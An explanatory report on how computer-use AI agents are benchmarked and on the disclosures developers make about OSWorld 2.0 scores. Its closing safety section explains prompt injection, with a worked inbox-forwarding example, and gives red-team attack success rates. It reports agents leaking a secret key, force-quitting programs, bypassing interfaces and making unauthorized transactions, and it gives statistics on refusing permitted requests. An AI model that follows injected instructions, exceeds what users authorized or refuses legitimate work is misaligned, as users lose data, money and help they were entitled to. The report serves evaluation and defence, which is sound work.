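XLANG Lab argues that each further point of completion takes far more tokens. GPT-5.5 reached about 14% with 37,000 tokens per task, while Opus 4.7 used about 150,000 to reach 18.2% and Opus 4.8 used about 225,000 to reach 20.5%. These figures come from three different models, so they don't show that one model would improve if it used more tokens. A better model could also raise completion without using more tokens, and GPT-6 Astra has since done well on long tasks with fewer than 20,000.

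### What cua-speedrun measures

The OSWorld 2.0 launch table does not include elapsed time, which depends on the test computers as well as the model. XLANG Lab's harness also waits three seconds after each action, which adds about 16 minutes to a run of 318 single actions. The cua-speedrun project of Aggarwal and colleagues, released in September 2026, runs every agent on the same type of virtual machine so that the times are comparable.

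The clock runs from when the agent receives the instruction until it finishes or reaches its limit, so setup and scoring are excluded. The software also records how much of that time the agent took and how much the computer took. Cost includes model calls but not virtual machine rental.

To reduce running time, Aggarwal and colleagues looked for a small set of tasks that would give nearly the same results as a large one. They first removed OSWorld tasks that depend on live public services, which left 295. They then chose 50 on which earlier models had shown a similar pattern of successes and failures. To test this method, they left out one model at a time and used the others to choose the tasks. The omitted model's score on the subset differed from its score on all 295 by 2.2 points on average. The subset takes about 15% of the original running time, but each task is worth two points, so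 small gaps between agents' scores mean little.

These are some of the results on the 50 tasks:

| Model and reasoning effort | Score | Average time | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, highest | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 s | $0.53 |
| Kimi K3, highest | 89.6% | 444 s | $0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 s | $0.39 |
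| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 61.8% | 74 s | $0.01 |

The top five scores are within two tasks of each other, but the slowest of those agents took five times as long as the fastest. Astra's average of 90 seconds is below the students' median of about 112 seconds on the full OSWorld, although the task sets differ. The best agents no longer need tens of minutes for work that takes a person a few minutes.

On the 52 longer tasks from OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored 75.0% in about 15 minutes at high effort and 76.9% in about 21 minutes at the highest effort. Claude Opus 5 at low effort scored 52.1% in 23 minutes and cost $10.0 per task, compared with $7.4 for Astra at high effort. For every open-weight model tested, on either benchmark, a faster model and a cheaper model scored at least as well.

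The fastest agents saved time mostly by writing less and taking fewer turns. Making the computer respond faster did not help. Most test software pauses for about two seconds after an action, but Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that returns a screenshot within about 30 milliseconds. This cut the time taken by the computer from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, excluding waits the agent requested, yet Astra's total time rose from 90 to 99 seconds.

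The screenshots now arrived before the programs had finished responding. In one task, Astra opened the Save As window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and requested another one 5.8 seconds later. A wait of a tenth of a second would have been enough. Astra's score barely changed, but the cost per task rose from $0.53 to $0.91.

### One neutral harness or each developer's own

A benchmark's organizers can run every model in one harness, or each developer can use its own. With one harness, a higher score is more likely to come from a better model than from better prompts, a larger budget or extra tools. Outsiders can also repeat the test. Epoch AI takes its OSWorld 2.0 results from the public leaderboard at the default 500 steps, and records each run's reasoning setting, tool setting and cost.

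However, a harness can be the same for everyone and still suit some models better than others. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna through a simple connection to the model and through Codex, OpenAI's own agent software:

| Reasoning effort | Simple connection | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 61.8% in 74 s | 75.6% in 145 s |
| Medium | 75.6% in 119 s | 67.6% in 189 s |
| High | 81.6% in 161 s | 79.6% in 325 s |

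At low effort, Luna would rank below GPT-5.6 Sol (65.8%) with the simple connection and above it with Codex. An evaluator who chose either setup as the neutral harness would therefore have influenced the ranking.

A shared harness can also contain errors that affect only some models. Aggarwal and colleagues found that one harness for Gemini scrolled up when the model issued a command to scroll down. Another, for Qwen3.5, carried out only the first of several tool calls and discarded the rest. Such errors look like a lack of skill in the model, and a developer is more likely than an outsider to notice them.

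In XLANG Lab's OSWorld 2.0 runs, all the models had the same tasks, step budget and type of observation, but the Claude models acted through Anthropic's computer-use tool while the others wrote mouse and keyboard commands in Python. This lets each model act in a form that suits it but makes the test less uniform.

Customers usually get a model and its developer's software together, which is the argument for testing the model in the developer's own harness. A company that plans to use Codex needs to know how well Codex works, not how its model would do in a research harness. But a developer can adjust its harness until it does well on one benchmark. Claude Mythos Preview's score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 79.6% to 85.4% after Anthropic revised its harness, according to Steel.dev's records. The revision may have fixed real faults, but a reader who saw only the two scores might think the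 model had improved.

The choice of harness doesn't always change a score much. Steel.dev lists two partial scores for Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, 55.7% from Anthropic and 54.8% from XLANG Lab. The gap is much larger for MiniMax M3, which earned 22.3% of the credit in XLANG Lab's run, where it took 327 turns per task, and about 4% in cua-speedrun, where it took fewer than 100. The two groups used different sets of tasks, so the harness may explain only part of that gap. Running the model in both harnesses on the same tasks would show how much.

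## What developers disclose about their scores

Readers can account for differences in tasks, harnesses and settings only if the developer describes them. On OSWorld 2.0, some developers have described them in detail, while others have published little more than a score. Claude Opus 5 has four widely quoted partial scores on the benchmark, from 68.3% to 75.4%, and each can be traced to a published source.

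### Tracing the Opus 5 scores

The oldest of the four scores, 70.57%, comes from the Opus 5 system card, which Anthropic published on July 24, 2026. Anthropic ran the test itself, with a 1080p screen and up to 500 steps per task, and averaged five runs. It used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.8, as the judge. Anthropic didn't name the version of the tasks, but it can't have been the August release, which came out after the card.

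This figure of about 71% is almost certainly a partial score. Anthropic called it a "first-attempt success rate" in July, which most readers would take to mean the share of tasks Opus 5 completed. But Steel.dev lists it as a partial score, and when Anthropic ran Opus 5 again on corrected tasks for its September card, the model completed 39.6% of them.

The 75.4% comes from the September run, which Anthropic published on September 1 in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1. The run used the August tasks with the fixes described earlier, made partly by the maintainers and partly by Anthropic. Anthropic states that the new results replace the July ones. It also reports using the maximum reasoning setting. It did not report the setting for this test in July, so part of the rise could come from a different setting.

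The new tasks and grading raised some models' scores more than others'. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 66.1% to 72.9%, and Opus 5's lead over it shrank from 4.5 points to 2.5.

OpenAI reported the 70.2% score in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. According to a footnote, the benchmark's authors, not OpenAI, ran the test, using the official settings and the offline subset of the August version.

This figure nearly matches the 70.57% partly by coincidence, because the two runs used different tasks and different evaluators. OpenAI reported 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol at its launch and 65.7% on the offline subset, which hints at how much the tasks matter. If the subset also added about 3 points to Opus 5's score, Opus 5 would have scored about 67% on the full earlier set under the official settings. This estimate is rough, because the 65.7% came from a test that also simulated response times.

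The lowest score, 68.3%, comes from Snorkel AI, the benchmark's research and data partner. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 at maximum reasoning effort, with several actions per turn and a completion rate of 31.43%, but doesn't name the task version. A second row for Opus 5 has the same labels but a partial score of 77.67% and a completion rate of 44.33%. The table has two rows for each of the model's five reasoning settings, with no explanation of how they differ, so someone quoting Snorkel AI could choose either 68% or 78%.

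Both rows may be missing some tasks. Their completion rates, 31.43% and 44.33%, match 33 of 105 tasks and 43 of 97. Neither rate is possible for one complete run of 108 tasks, or for the average of two to five such runs.

These differences affect how far Opus 5 appears to be ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Where the comparison appears | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 70.6% | 62.6% | 8.0 points |
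| Snorkel AI, lower row for Opus 5 | 68.3% | 62.7% | 5.6 points |
| OpenAI, September | 70.2% | 65.7% | 4.5 points |

Opus 5 leads in all three comparisons, so the order of the two models seems fairly reliable, though the size of the lead does not. Anthropic's comparison is the weakest of the three because Anthropic ran Opus 5 itself but took the other model's score from OpenAI's launch post, and OpenAI had obtained that score with its own setup.

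### How developers reported OSWorld 2.0

Four large developers published scores on the benchmark in the months after its release. The entries below for GPT-5.6 Sol, Muse Spark 1.3 and Gemini 4 Argon come from Steel.dev, which records how each developer described its run. A dash marks information missing from the source.

| Model | Developer | Partial score | Tasks completed | Tasks used | How the developer arrived at the score |
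|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 62.6% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 70.6% | – | Version not named | Average of five runs |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% | August version with extra fixes | Average of five runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6% | – | August offline subset | Best result at any reasoning setting |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% | August version | – |
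| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 69.2% | – | August offline subset | Best of three runs |

No two developers in this table used both the same tasks and the same way of arriving at a score. Google and OpenAI both reported scores on the offline subset, but these are not quite comparable because Google took the best of three runs and OpenAI took the best of several reasoning settings.

Choosing the best run raises a score even if the model hasn't changed. If an agent's runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of three will on average be about 1.7 points above the agent's true mean. Google's practice therefore probably makes the 3.4-point gap between Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra look a little narrower than it is. OpenAI's choice to report the best reasoning setting is easier to defend, because customers can select that setting in advance but can't select the luckiest run.

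Four of the six reports omit completion rates. Steel.dev found none in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launch, and it ranks models by partial score partly because OpenAI reported the result that way. Epoch AI charts completion rates, so it can't plot a model whose developer publishes only the partial score unless someone else runs the test.

OpenAI disclosed even less about its next model, GPT-6.1 Sol. At launch, it said only that the model scored 2.1 percentage points below Astra on this test. Steel.dev calculated the listed score of 70.5% by subtracting that gap from Astra's score.

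Fable 5.1 comes with safety filters that can stop it during a task. For its September report, Anthropic left these filters on and scored every task they interrupted as zero. Anthropic notes that this probably lowered the scores of both Fable models, but it doesn't give the number of tasks affected. Each interrupted task would lower a score by up to 0.9 points. The 77.9% is therefore a fair estimate of what a customer would get, but it probably understates what the model can do.

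### The dispute over modified tasks

Anthropic calls the changes to the tasks and grading scripts in its September run "fixes", while OpenAI describes the same run as using "modified tasks and modified grading". OpenAI's own table uses the official-settings result for Opus 5 and leaves the Fable 5.1 cell empty, so Astra's 72.6% is the highest score in the row. Astra would have been second if OpenAI had included Anthropic's 77.9%.

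OpenAI had a good reason to leave the number out, because the tasks were different and Anthropic itself had warned against comparing its new results with those from earlier releases. Timing may also have mattered. Yutori's ranking already listed Astra's score on September 3, two days after Anthropic published its card, so the benchmark's authors had little time to test Fable 5.1 before OpenAI's announcement.

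But OpenAI did not apply the rule everywhere. The same announcement compares models on BenchCAD, a test in which a model writes code for three-dimensional parts. Anthropic had modified that test too, but OpenAI printed Fable 5.1's score (84.3%) beside Astra's (95.9%), with a footnote about the changes. OpenAI may have had no official-settings result to use for BenchCAD. Still, someone who reads only the table will see a modified score on a test Astra wins easily, and won't see that Astra would have lost on the test whose score was left out.

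Anthropic listed its three changes to BenchCAD and noted that two were already in the benchmark's public code. It didn't list its changes to OSWorld 2.0 or report whether the maintainers had accepted them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it repaired checkers that rejected correct work, which would make its score more accurate, or made some tasks easier. Anthropic did rerun Opus 5 and Fable 5 under the new conditions, so its own models can be compared fairly with each other.

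Snorkel AI lists no OSWorld 2.0 score for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November, though it lists both models on other benchmarks. Its newest OSWorld 2.0 entries include Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.3.

According to Steel.dev, Alibaba published both a partial score (52.3%) and a completion rate (19.4%) for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next but did not disclose the task version. Xiaomi reported an OSWorld-Verified score for MiMo-V2.6-Pro without the step budget, number of runs or harness settings, according to Steel.dev's entry for the model.

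### The first notes on test settings

In 2025, developers began to publish separate notes on how they tested computer use. That January, OpenAI released six pages on the model behind its Operator agent. They include full prompts, with the advice on particular websites described earlier, and the sampling settings: one attempt per task, a temperature of 0.6 (which controls how random the model's answers are) and at most 200 steps.

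The exact wording of a prompt is worth publishing because it may affect the score. In its OSWorld prompt, OpenAI told the model that it had full authority to act, that the user would not be watching and that it should not ask for confirmation. OpenAI also advised it to copy and paste wherever a typing mistake was likely. A customer's agent that has to ask before sending an email works under different instructions and might score lower on the same tasks.

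OpenAI also disclosed that it had removed 35 WebVoyager tasks that no longer worked, and warned that scores might not be comparable because other groups had removed different tasks. But it did not list the removed tasks in the note, or give a margin of error or the cost of the tests.

Google DeepMind published a similar note for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use in October 2025, explaining that results are sensitive to the agent's environment and instructions. For Online-Mind2Web, the company removed the model's search and navigation functions because the benchmark's rules require the agent to stay on the given website. For WebVoyager, it moved dates in the tasks into the future and dropped tasks that were still impossible, leaving 559 of the original 643. OpenAI's removals would have left 608, so the two companies reported WebVoyager scores on sets that differed by at least 49 tasks.

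Google also described how it tested a competitor's model, Claude, on the phone benchmark AndroidWorld. Google removed the actions that don't exist on a phone from its own model's list of functions. Claude's computer-use tool came with a fixed list, so Google added a sentence to the prompt telling Claude not to use eleven actions, such as dragging with the left mouse button. A model told not to use a function may do worse than one that never had it. Google didn't measure this effect, but it published the prompt, so readers can see how the two setups differed.

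Google had an outside company, Browserbase, test the Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models on two web benchmarks. Browserbase ran all three models with the same harness and prompts, on the same websites and on the same day, and people judged every result. This is stronger evidence of how the models rank than a table of self-reported scores, although Google chose the evaluator and published the results.

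The 2026 reports on OSWorld 2.0 contain more about scoring and less about instructions than these notes do. Anthropic now names the judge model and reports the number of runs and both kinds of score, but its section on the benchmark omits the prompt.

### Corrections to system cards

A developer can also publish a score with a wrong description of how it was graded. Anthropic (2026) corrected its description of BenchCAD in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 25. The original description had included a grading change that was not yet in place when Anthropic ran the published tests. The scores stayed the same, but anyone who had tried to reproduce them from that description would have used a different grading rule and might have got different results.

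Other corrections concern the benchmark's name or the model's training. In February 2026, at least a day after publishing the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed every mention of "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified". The two versions have different instructions and checkers.

In November 2025, Anthropic made a more serious correction to its card for Claude Opus 4.5. It had stated that the only data it trained on from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles, was the public training set. It had actually trained on part of a mixture of the public training and test sets. Anthropic also replaced a chart of scores on public puzzles with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used in training.

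Developers sometimes find errors in their own harnesses. While preparing the Opus 5 card, Anthropic found that its harness had been truncating PDFs longer than 100 pages in GDP.pdf, a document-reading test. Scores rose considerably after the fix, so Anthropic retested its older models before comparing them with the new one. Otherwise, part of the gain from the fix would have looked like an improvement in the model.

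The dated list of changes at the front of Anthropic's cards is more useful than a document that lists none, because someone who copied a score early can check whether it still holds. Publishing corrections may still make a developer look more careless than one that silently replaces a number or never checks. Rankings and news reports don't always reflect corrections, so anyone quoting a score should record the card's date as well as its title.

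### What a published score needs

Several groups have written standards for reporting AI tests. None is specific to computer use, but together they cover most of the problems above.

Academic researchers published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025 for people who build tests of agents. It covers whether a task requires the skill it is supposed to test, whether the grading matches actual success, and whether the builders report known flaws and statistical uncertainty. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, led by researchers at Princeton, applies similar ideas. Its team runs different models in a shared harness, reports cost next to accuracy, and publishes the logs.

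STREAM, also from 2025, is a standard for what developers write about chemical and biological tests in their model reports. It calls for enough detail for an outside expert to judge the result, including details of the questions, the grading, the effort to get the model's best performance and the human comparison. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, which covers everything from choosing a benchmark to analyzing and reporting the results.

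Developers need to disclose a few more details for computer-use benchmarks, because scores also depend on websites, simulated users, safety filters and the number of actions an agent can take. The table below lists the information a reader needs to interpret an OSWorld 2.0 score and compares two reports from September 2026: the section on the benchmark in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, and the benchmark's row in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, with the accompanying notes and text.

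| What a reader needs | Anthropic on Fable 5.1 | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Task version, number of tasks and any changes | August version, 108 tasks; extra fixes mentioned but not listed | August version, offline subset; number of tasks not given |
| Completion rate and partial score | Both | Partial score only |
| Reasoning setting | Maximum | Best result at any setting |
| Safety filters | On; interrupted tasks score zero | Not given |
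| What the agent sees and can do, with the prompt | Screenshots, mouse and keyboard; no prompt | Not given |
| Step budget | 500 | Not given |
| Judge model and simulated user | Judge named, simulated user not named | Not given |
| Number of runs and margin of error | Average of five; no margin stated | Not given |
| Who ran the test | Anthropic | OpenAI for its own models, the benchmark's authors for Claude |
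| Cost or time | Chart of price against score | About 40 minutes per task, in a simulation |
| Result for each task | Not given | Not given |

Anthropic's report is more complete, partly because a system card of more than 200 pages has more room than a launch announcement. But most of the items missing from OpenAI's announcement are short. OpenAI could have given the completion rate, step budget and number of runs in one more sentence of its footnote.

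Anthropic's most important omission is the list of fixes, because its score depends on them and nobody else can repeat the run without them. OpenAI's is the completion rate. Astra's partial score of 72.6% is 5.3 points below Fable 5.1's, but without the completion rate, readers can't tell which model finishes more tasks.

Neither company published per-task results, which would help outsiders check a comparison more than any other disclosure. Outsiders could then leave out the tasks that Anthropic changed and compare the two models on the rest. They could also use the paired method described earlier to test whether a gap of a few points is larger than chance would likely produce.

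### Benchmark makers and rankings with a stake in the results

Some of the organizations that build, run or rank these tests also sell products that the results can promote. Simular, one of the companies behind OSWorld 2.0, sells a computer-use agent called Sai. It reported a partial score of 73.0% for Sai at $15.70 per task, which puts Sai second on Steel.dev's list, just above GPT-6 Astra. Ranking by partial score favors Simular, because Sai completed only 28.25% of the tasks, fewer than Muse Spark 1.3 (32.0%), which is well below it on the list.

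As co-authors, Simular and Snorkel AI could also have seen tasks and checkers before the public release. A company with early access could adjust its agent to suit the test without training on the answers, for instance by making sure its harness handles the programs the tasks use. There is no evidence that Simular did this, but its score would be more convincing if someone outside the project had repeated the run. Any advantage from early access should fade now that the tasks are public.

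A ranking's publisher can also have an interest in the results. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) includes the company's own agent, Navigator n2, which ranks sixth with 500 steps, at 65.2%, and first with 300 steps, at 62.0%. Its six competitors in the 300-step ranking are all models from the benchmark's June launch, because the developers of newer models have mostly published only 500-step results. Yutori discloses in a footnote that it supplied the 300-step result itself.

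A less obvious problem with the same ranking is that it lists scores from three different tests in one column: Fable 5.1's 77.9% (modified tasks), Astra's 72.6% (offline subset) and Opus 5's 70.6% (earlier tasks). It has no column for the task version, so readers could mistake the order for a comparison on the same test.

Another concern is developers funding the benchmarks used to test their models. The best-known example is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, as OpenAI announced a record score on the test, and later admitted that it should have been more open. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and the benchmark may well have been sound. But mathematicians who wrote problems for it and readers who relied on its results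 had not known about OpenAI's funding and access.

Grading can also create a conflict of interest. Anthropic used its own Opus 4.8 to judge Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, and a model may give higher scores to work that resembles its own. In OSWorld 2.0, any such bias could have only a small effect on the partial score, because programs determine almost nine-tenths of that score. Using a second judge from another developer would show whether there was any effect.

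### Re-runs by maintainers

The people who maintain a benchmark can test a model themselves instead of accepting the developer's number, as XLANG Lab does for the original OSWorld, with the same settings for every model. For OSWorld 2.0, the other runs available come mostly from the benchmark's makers and partners. Four models have a score from their developer and another from XLANG Lab or Snorkel AI:

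| Model | Developer's partial score | Other partial score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | 68.3% (Snorkel AI) | +2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.7% | 54.8% (XLANG Lab) | +0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.6% | 62.7% (Snorkel AI) | −0.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 69.6% (Snorkel AI) | −2.7 |

The differences nearly cancel out, so there is no sign here that developers systematically inflate their scores. But the evidence is thin. It covers only four models, the task versions may differ, and the result for Opus 5 depends on which of Snorkel AI's two unexplained rows is correct. If it is the higher row, Anthropic's own score would be 7 points lower than Snorkel AI's. Partial scores can also agree when completion rates differ. Meta reported that Muse Spark 1.3 completed 32.0% of the tasks, while Snorkel AI lists 39.25%.

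Maintainers can't always keep up with new models. On September 3, Yutori noted that the official OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard had not changed since June 25. Yet OpenAI cited that leaderboard as showing that the benchmark's authors had reproduced Claude's results on the offline subset. Both could be right if the authors keep the offline results in a separate list, but a reader checking the 70.2% would have to know where to find it.

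Steel.dev says that reproductions without the involvement of the benchmark's authors are still rare. A full run costs thousands of dollars for some models, and an outsider who gets a different score has to work out whether the model, the harness or a task that failed to start caused the difference.

When a benchmark's maintainer repeats a developer's test, the new score isn't always lower. R&D World lists Anthropic's own result for Claude Fable 5 on OSWorld-Verified as 85.0%. XLANG Lab's run in August, as copied by Yutori, gave 86.0%, a difference of about four tasks. The table gives the standard deviation as 0.0, but the lab ran the model only once, with a limit of 100 steps, and a single run can't show how much the score would vary.

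A score also depends on whether the evaluator leaves out the eight Google Drive tasks, as the lab allows. An agent that passes 310 of the other 361 tasks scores 85.9% without the Google Drive tasks, or 84.0% if it attempts them and they all fail to start properly. This 1.9-point difference is larger than the difference between Anthropic's result and the lab's.

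## Safety tests of computer use before release

An agent can complete a task and still do harm. In the OSWorld 2.0 run mentioned earlier, an agent uploaded a secret key with a code project, which could let anyone who found the key use the owner's account with an online service. In an audio-mixing task, an agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway. The disk then filled up, which can crash a computer.

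XLANG Lab found these cases with side-effect checks, which it wrote for some of the tasks. It reports the results separately from the score, which makes both easier to interpret. If leaking a key lowered an agent's score by 20 points, a score of 60% could mean that the agent had left work undone, or that it had done the work and exposed the user's account. A combined score would also penalize carelessness only in the tasks that have the checks. With separate reporting, though, an agent that leaks a key can rank above one that doesn't, because rankings list only completion rates and partial scores. Readers also need the completion rate to interpret side-effect counts, because an agent that never reaches the upload can't leak the key.

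The lab also studied how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 responded to obstacles. As described earlier, they sometimes bypassed the visible interface. They also extracted hidden data from an application in about 14% of 216 runs. One agent repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Many such shortcuts are harmless in a test, but on a real computer, force-quitting a program can destroy unsaved work.

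Developers test for three main risks before release:

| Risk | Where the harm starts | What counts as a failure | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user's request | The agent carries out a harmful request | Share of harmful requests refused |
| Prompt injection | Text on a page or in a file | The agent follows an attacker's instruction | Share of attacks that succeed |
| Unrequested damage | The agent's own choices | The agent does something harmful that the user did not authorize | Share of tasks with a harmful outcome |

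### Harmful requests and unnecessary refusals

Anthropic tests for misuse with 112 harmful tasks, each of which the model passes by refusing it. The model works on an isolated computer and can use both the GUI and typed commands. The tasks cover surveillance and unauthorized data collection, harmful content, and large-scale abuse.

Anthropic's coding test has 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 permitted ones, such as checking a website for weaknesses. The permitted requests are included to detect a model that refuses too much, since one that refused everything would score 100% on a test of only harmful tasks. The model attempts each request ten times. The results below come from Anthropic's September card. Anthropic ran both tests without its extra production safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards for approved users.

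| Model | Harmful computer tasks refused | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted coding requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.8% | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85.7% | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 90.7% | 96.9% |

Of the models compared, Opus 5 had the highest refusal rate on harmful computer tasks and the lowest on malicious coding requests, so a model's refusal rate on one kind of work does not reliably predict its rate on another. It refused nine more of the harmful computer tasks than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor mainly in tasks that involved gathering information about private individuals or producing fraudulent documents.

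When Anthropic launched Sonnet 5, it reported that the model refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turned down more legitimate ones. In the July version of the coding test, Sonnet 5 failed to help with about one permitted request in twelve. Someone refused help with a security check on their own website would have to rephrase the request or use another model. But a model that helps with everything will also help an attacker who describes the same job as a security check.

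These rates depend on the version of the test, as capability scores do. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 refused 89.0% of malicious coding requests. After updates to the test, the same model refused 83.6%.

OpenAI counts safe completions instead of refusals. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a run passes if neither the agent's answer nor its actions break the company's safety policies, so the agent can pass by doing only the harmless part of a request. OpenAI builds these tests from difficult examples from real use and runs them with system-level safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra handles requests to help plan a violent attack or commit fraud more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol.

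Anthropic tests a version of the model with less safety training to measure what it could do for someone who got past its refusals, which a refusal rate doesn't measure. In one test, the model runs a deceptive political campaign on simulated social media in two scenarios. This version of Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 23.5 and 26.0 for Opus 5. Anthropic judged the result inconclusive because the scores were near the maximum and Claude simulated the people being persuaded. The released models refused to take part.

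### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared file. For example, a user might ask only for a summary of their inbox, and the agent might forward private messages because one email contained an instruction to do so. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, since they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

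Evaluators test for prompt injection by placing a hostile instruction inside an ordinary task and checking whether the agent carries it out. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, collects attacks through public competitions. It selected about 1,800 that worked well across different models. They cover 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and GUI computer use, in which a deceived agent might leak or delete data, compromise a system or send money.

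Gray Swan reports the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. For 15 attempts, the results published in September were:

| Model | Chance of a successful attack | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Injection safeguards off, other classifiers on |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Injection safeguards off, other classifiers on |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Injection safeguards off, other classifiers on |
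| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | On |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Those in Google's public version, if any |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | – |

OpenAI published the two GPT results, and Anthropic published the others, including the one for Google's model. They report slightly different attack totals (1,810 and 1,804), so small differences between their figures mean little. Astra's large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is much more likely to be real.

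The average understates Fable 5.1's weakness in computer use. Its rate was 4.1% in GUI tasks, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use.

Attackers are more likely to succeed when they can make more attempts. In July, when the benchmark had 28 scenarios, a single attack on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the rate for 15 attempts would be about 38%. The lower measured rate suggests that some scenarios were easy to attack and others were very hard.

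Fixed attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker who fails can try something else. Gray Swan therefore also built Shade, an AI attacker that learns from its attempts. Gray Swan lets it practice on the test tasks themselves, which gives it an advantage that few real attackers have. In the computer-use test, Shade makes 200 attempts on each of 14 tasks. The last column adds Anthropic's probes, which inspect incoming text and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction:

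| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Tasks with at least one success, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, reasoning on | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% |
| Claude Opus 5, reasoning on | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 5, reasoning off | 3.57% | 4 of 14 | 3.29% |
| Claude Fable 5, reasoning on | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 1.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning on | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% |
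| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning off | 4.86% | 7 of 14 | 1.04% |

The first two rows represent two and five successes in 2,800 attempts, too few to rank the models. The effect of reasoning on Opus 5 is much clearer, but it does not appear in Anthropic's July card, which reported a rate of 0.39% with reasoning off. Gray Swan later discovered that the model had been reasoning in those runs because a default setting had changed. The corrected rate with reasoning off is nine times as high.

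A low rate may also reflect a weak attacker. Gray Swan built a stronger version of Shade for coding tasks by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, its success rate against Opus 5 with reasoning on was 90.9%, up from 2.7% for the older version. The computer-use rates don't show how well the models would resist a similarly improved attacker.

Anthropic tests browser use in its product Claude Cowork with ten attack attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded (2.64%). None succeeded with "auto mode" on, which combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Cowork always runs the probes, so the 2.64% rate applies to the model alone and not to the product. The auto mode result does not guarantee safety either, because testers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude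 Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to auto mode.

These tests also showed that one safeguard can weaken another. When a classifier suspects dangerous work in cybersecurity or biology, Fable 5.1 hands the request to an older Claude model. This happened in about 16% of the browser attempts, and the attacker succeeded in about 12% of those, compared with about 1% of the rest. Those attempts included 21 of the 29 successful attacks.

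OpenAI's own test uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses the GPT-Red approach to train its models, so Gray Swan's 8.5% figure is better evidence of how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks.

### Damage nobody asked for

OpenAI tests whether an agent causes damage the user didn't request, using tasks in workplace programs for messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales. The tasks deliberately include ambiguous instructions, items that look alike and complicated permissions, but every task can be completed safely. For example, if a user asks the agent to send a file to "Sam" and the address book lists two people with that name, a careful agent would ask which one the user means.

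Each rate below is the share of cases with a harmful outcome. OpenAI measured the rates with and without its confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the agent must stop and get the user's approval. The policy is on by default for users.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
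| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rates for some types of damage are higher than the overall rate, presumably because OpenAI calculates each rate only from tasks where that type of damage could occur.

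The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but hardly changed Astra's, and it did not reduce Astra's data leaks. A rule about asking first can't prevent leaks if the agent doesn't recognize that it is about to disclose something.

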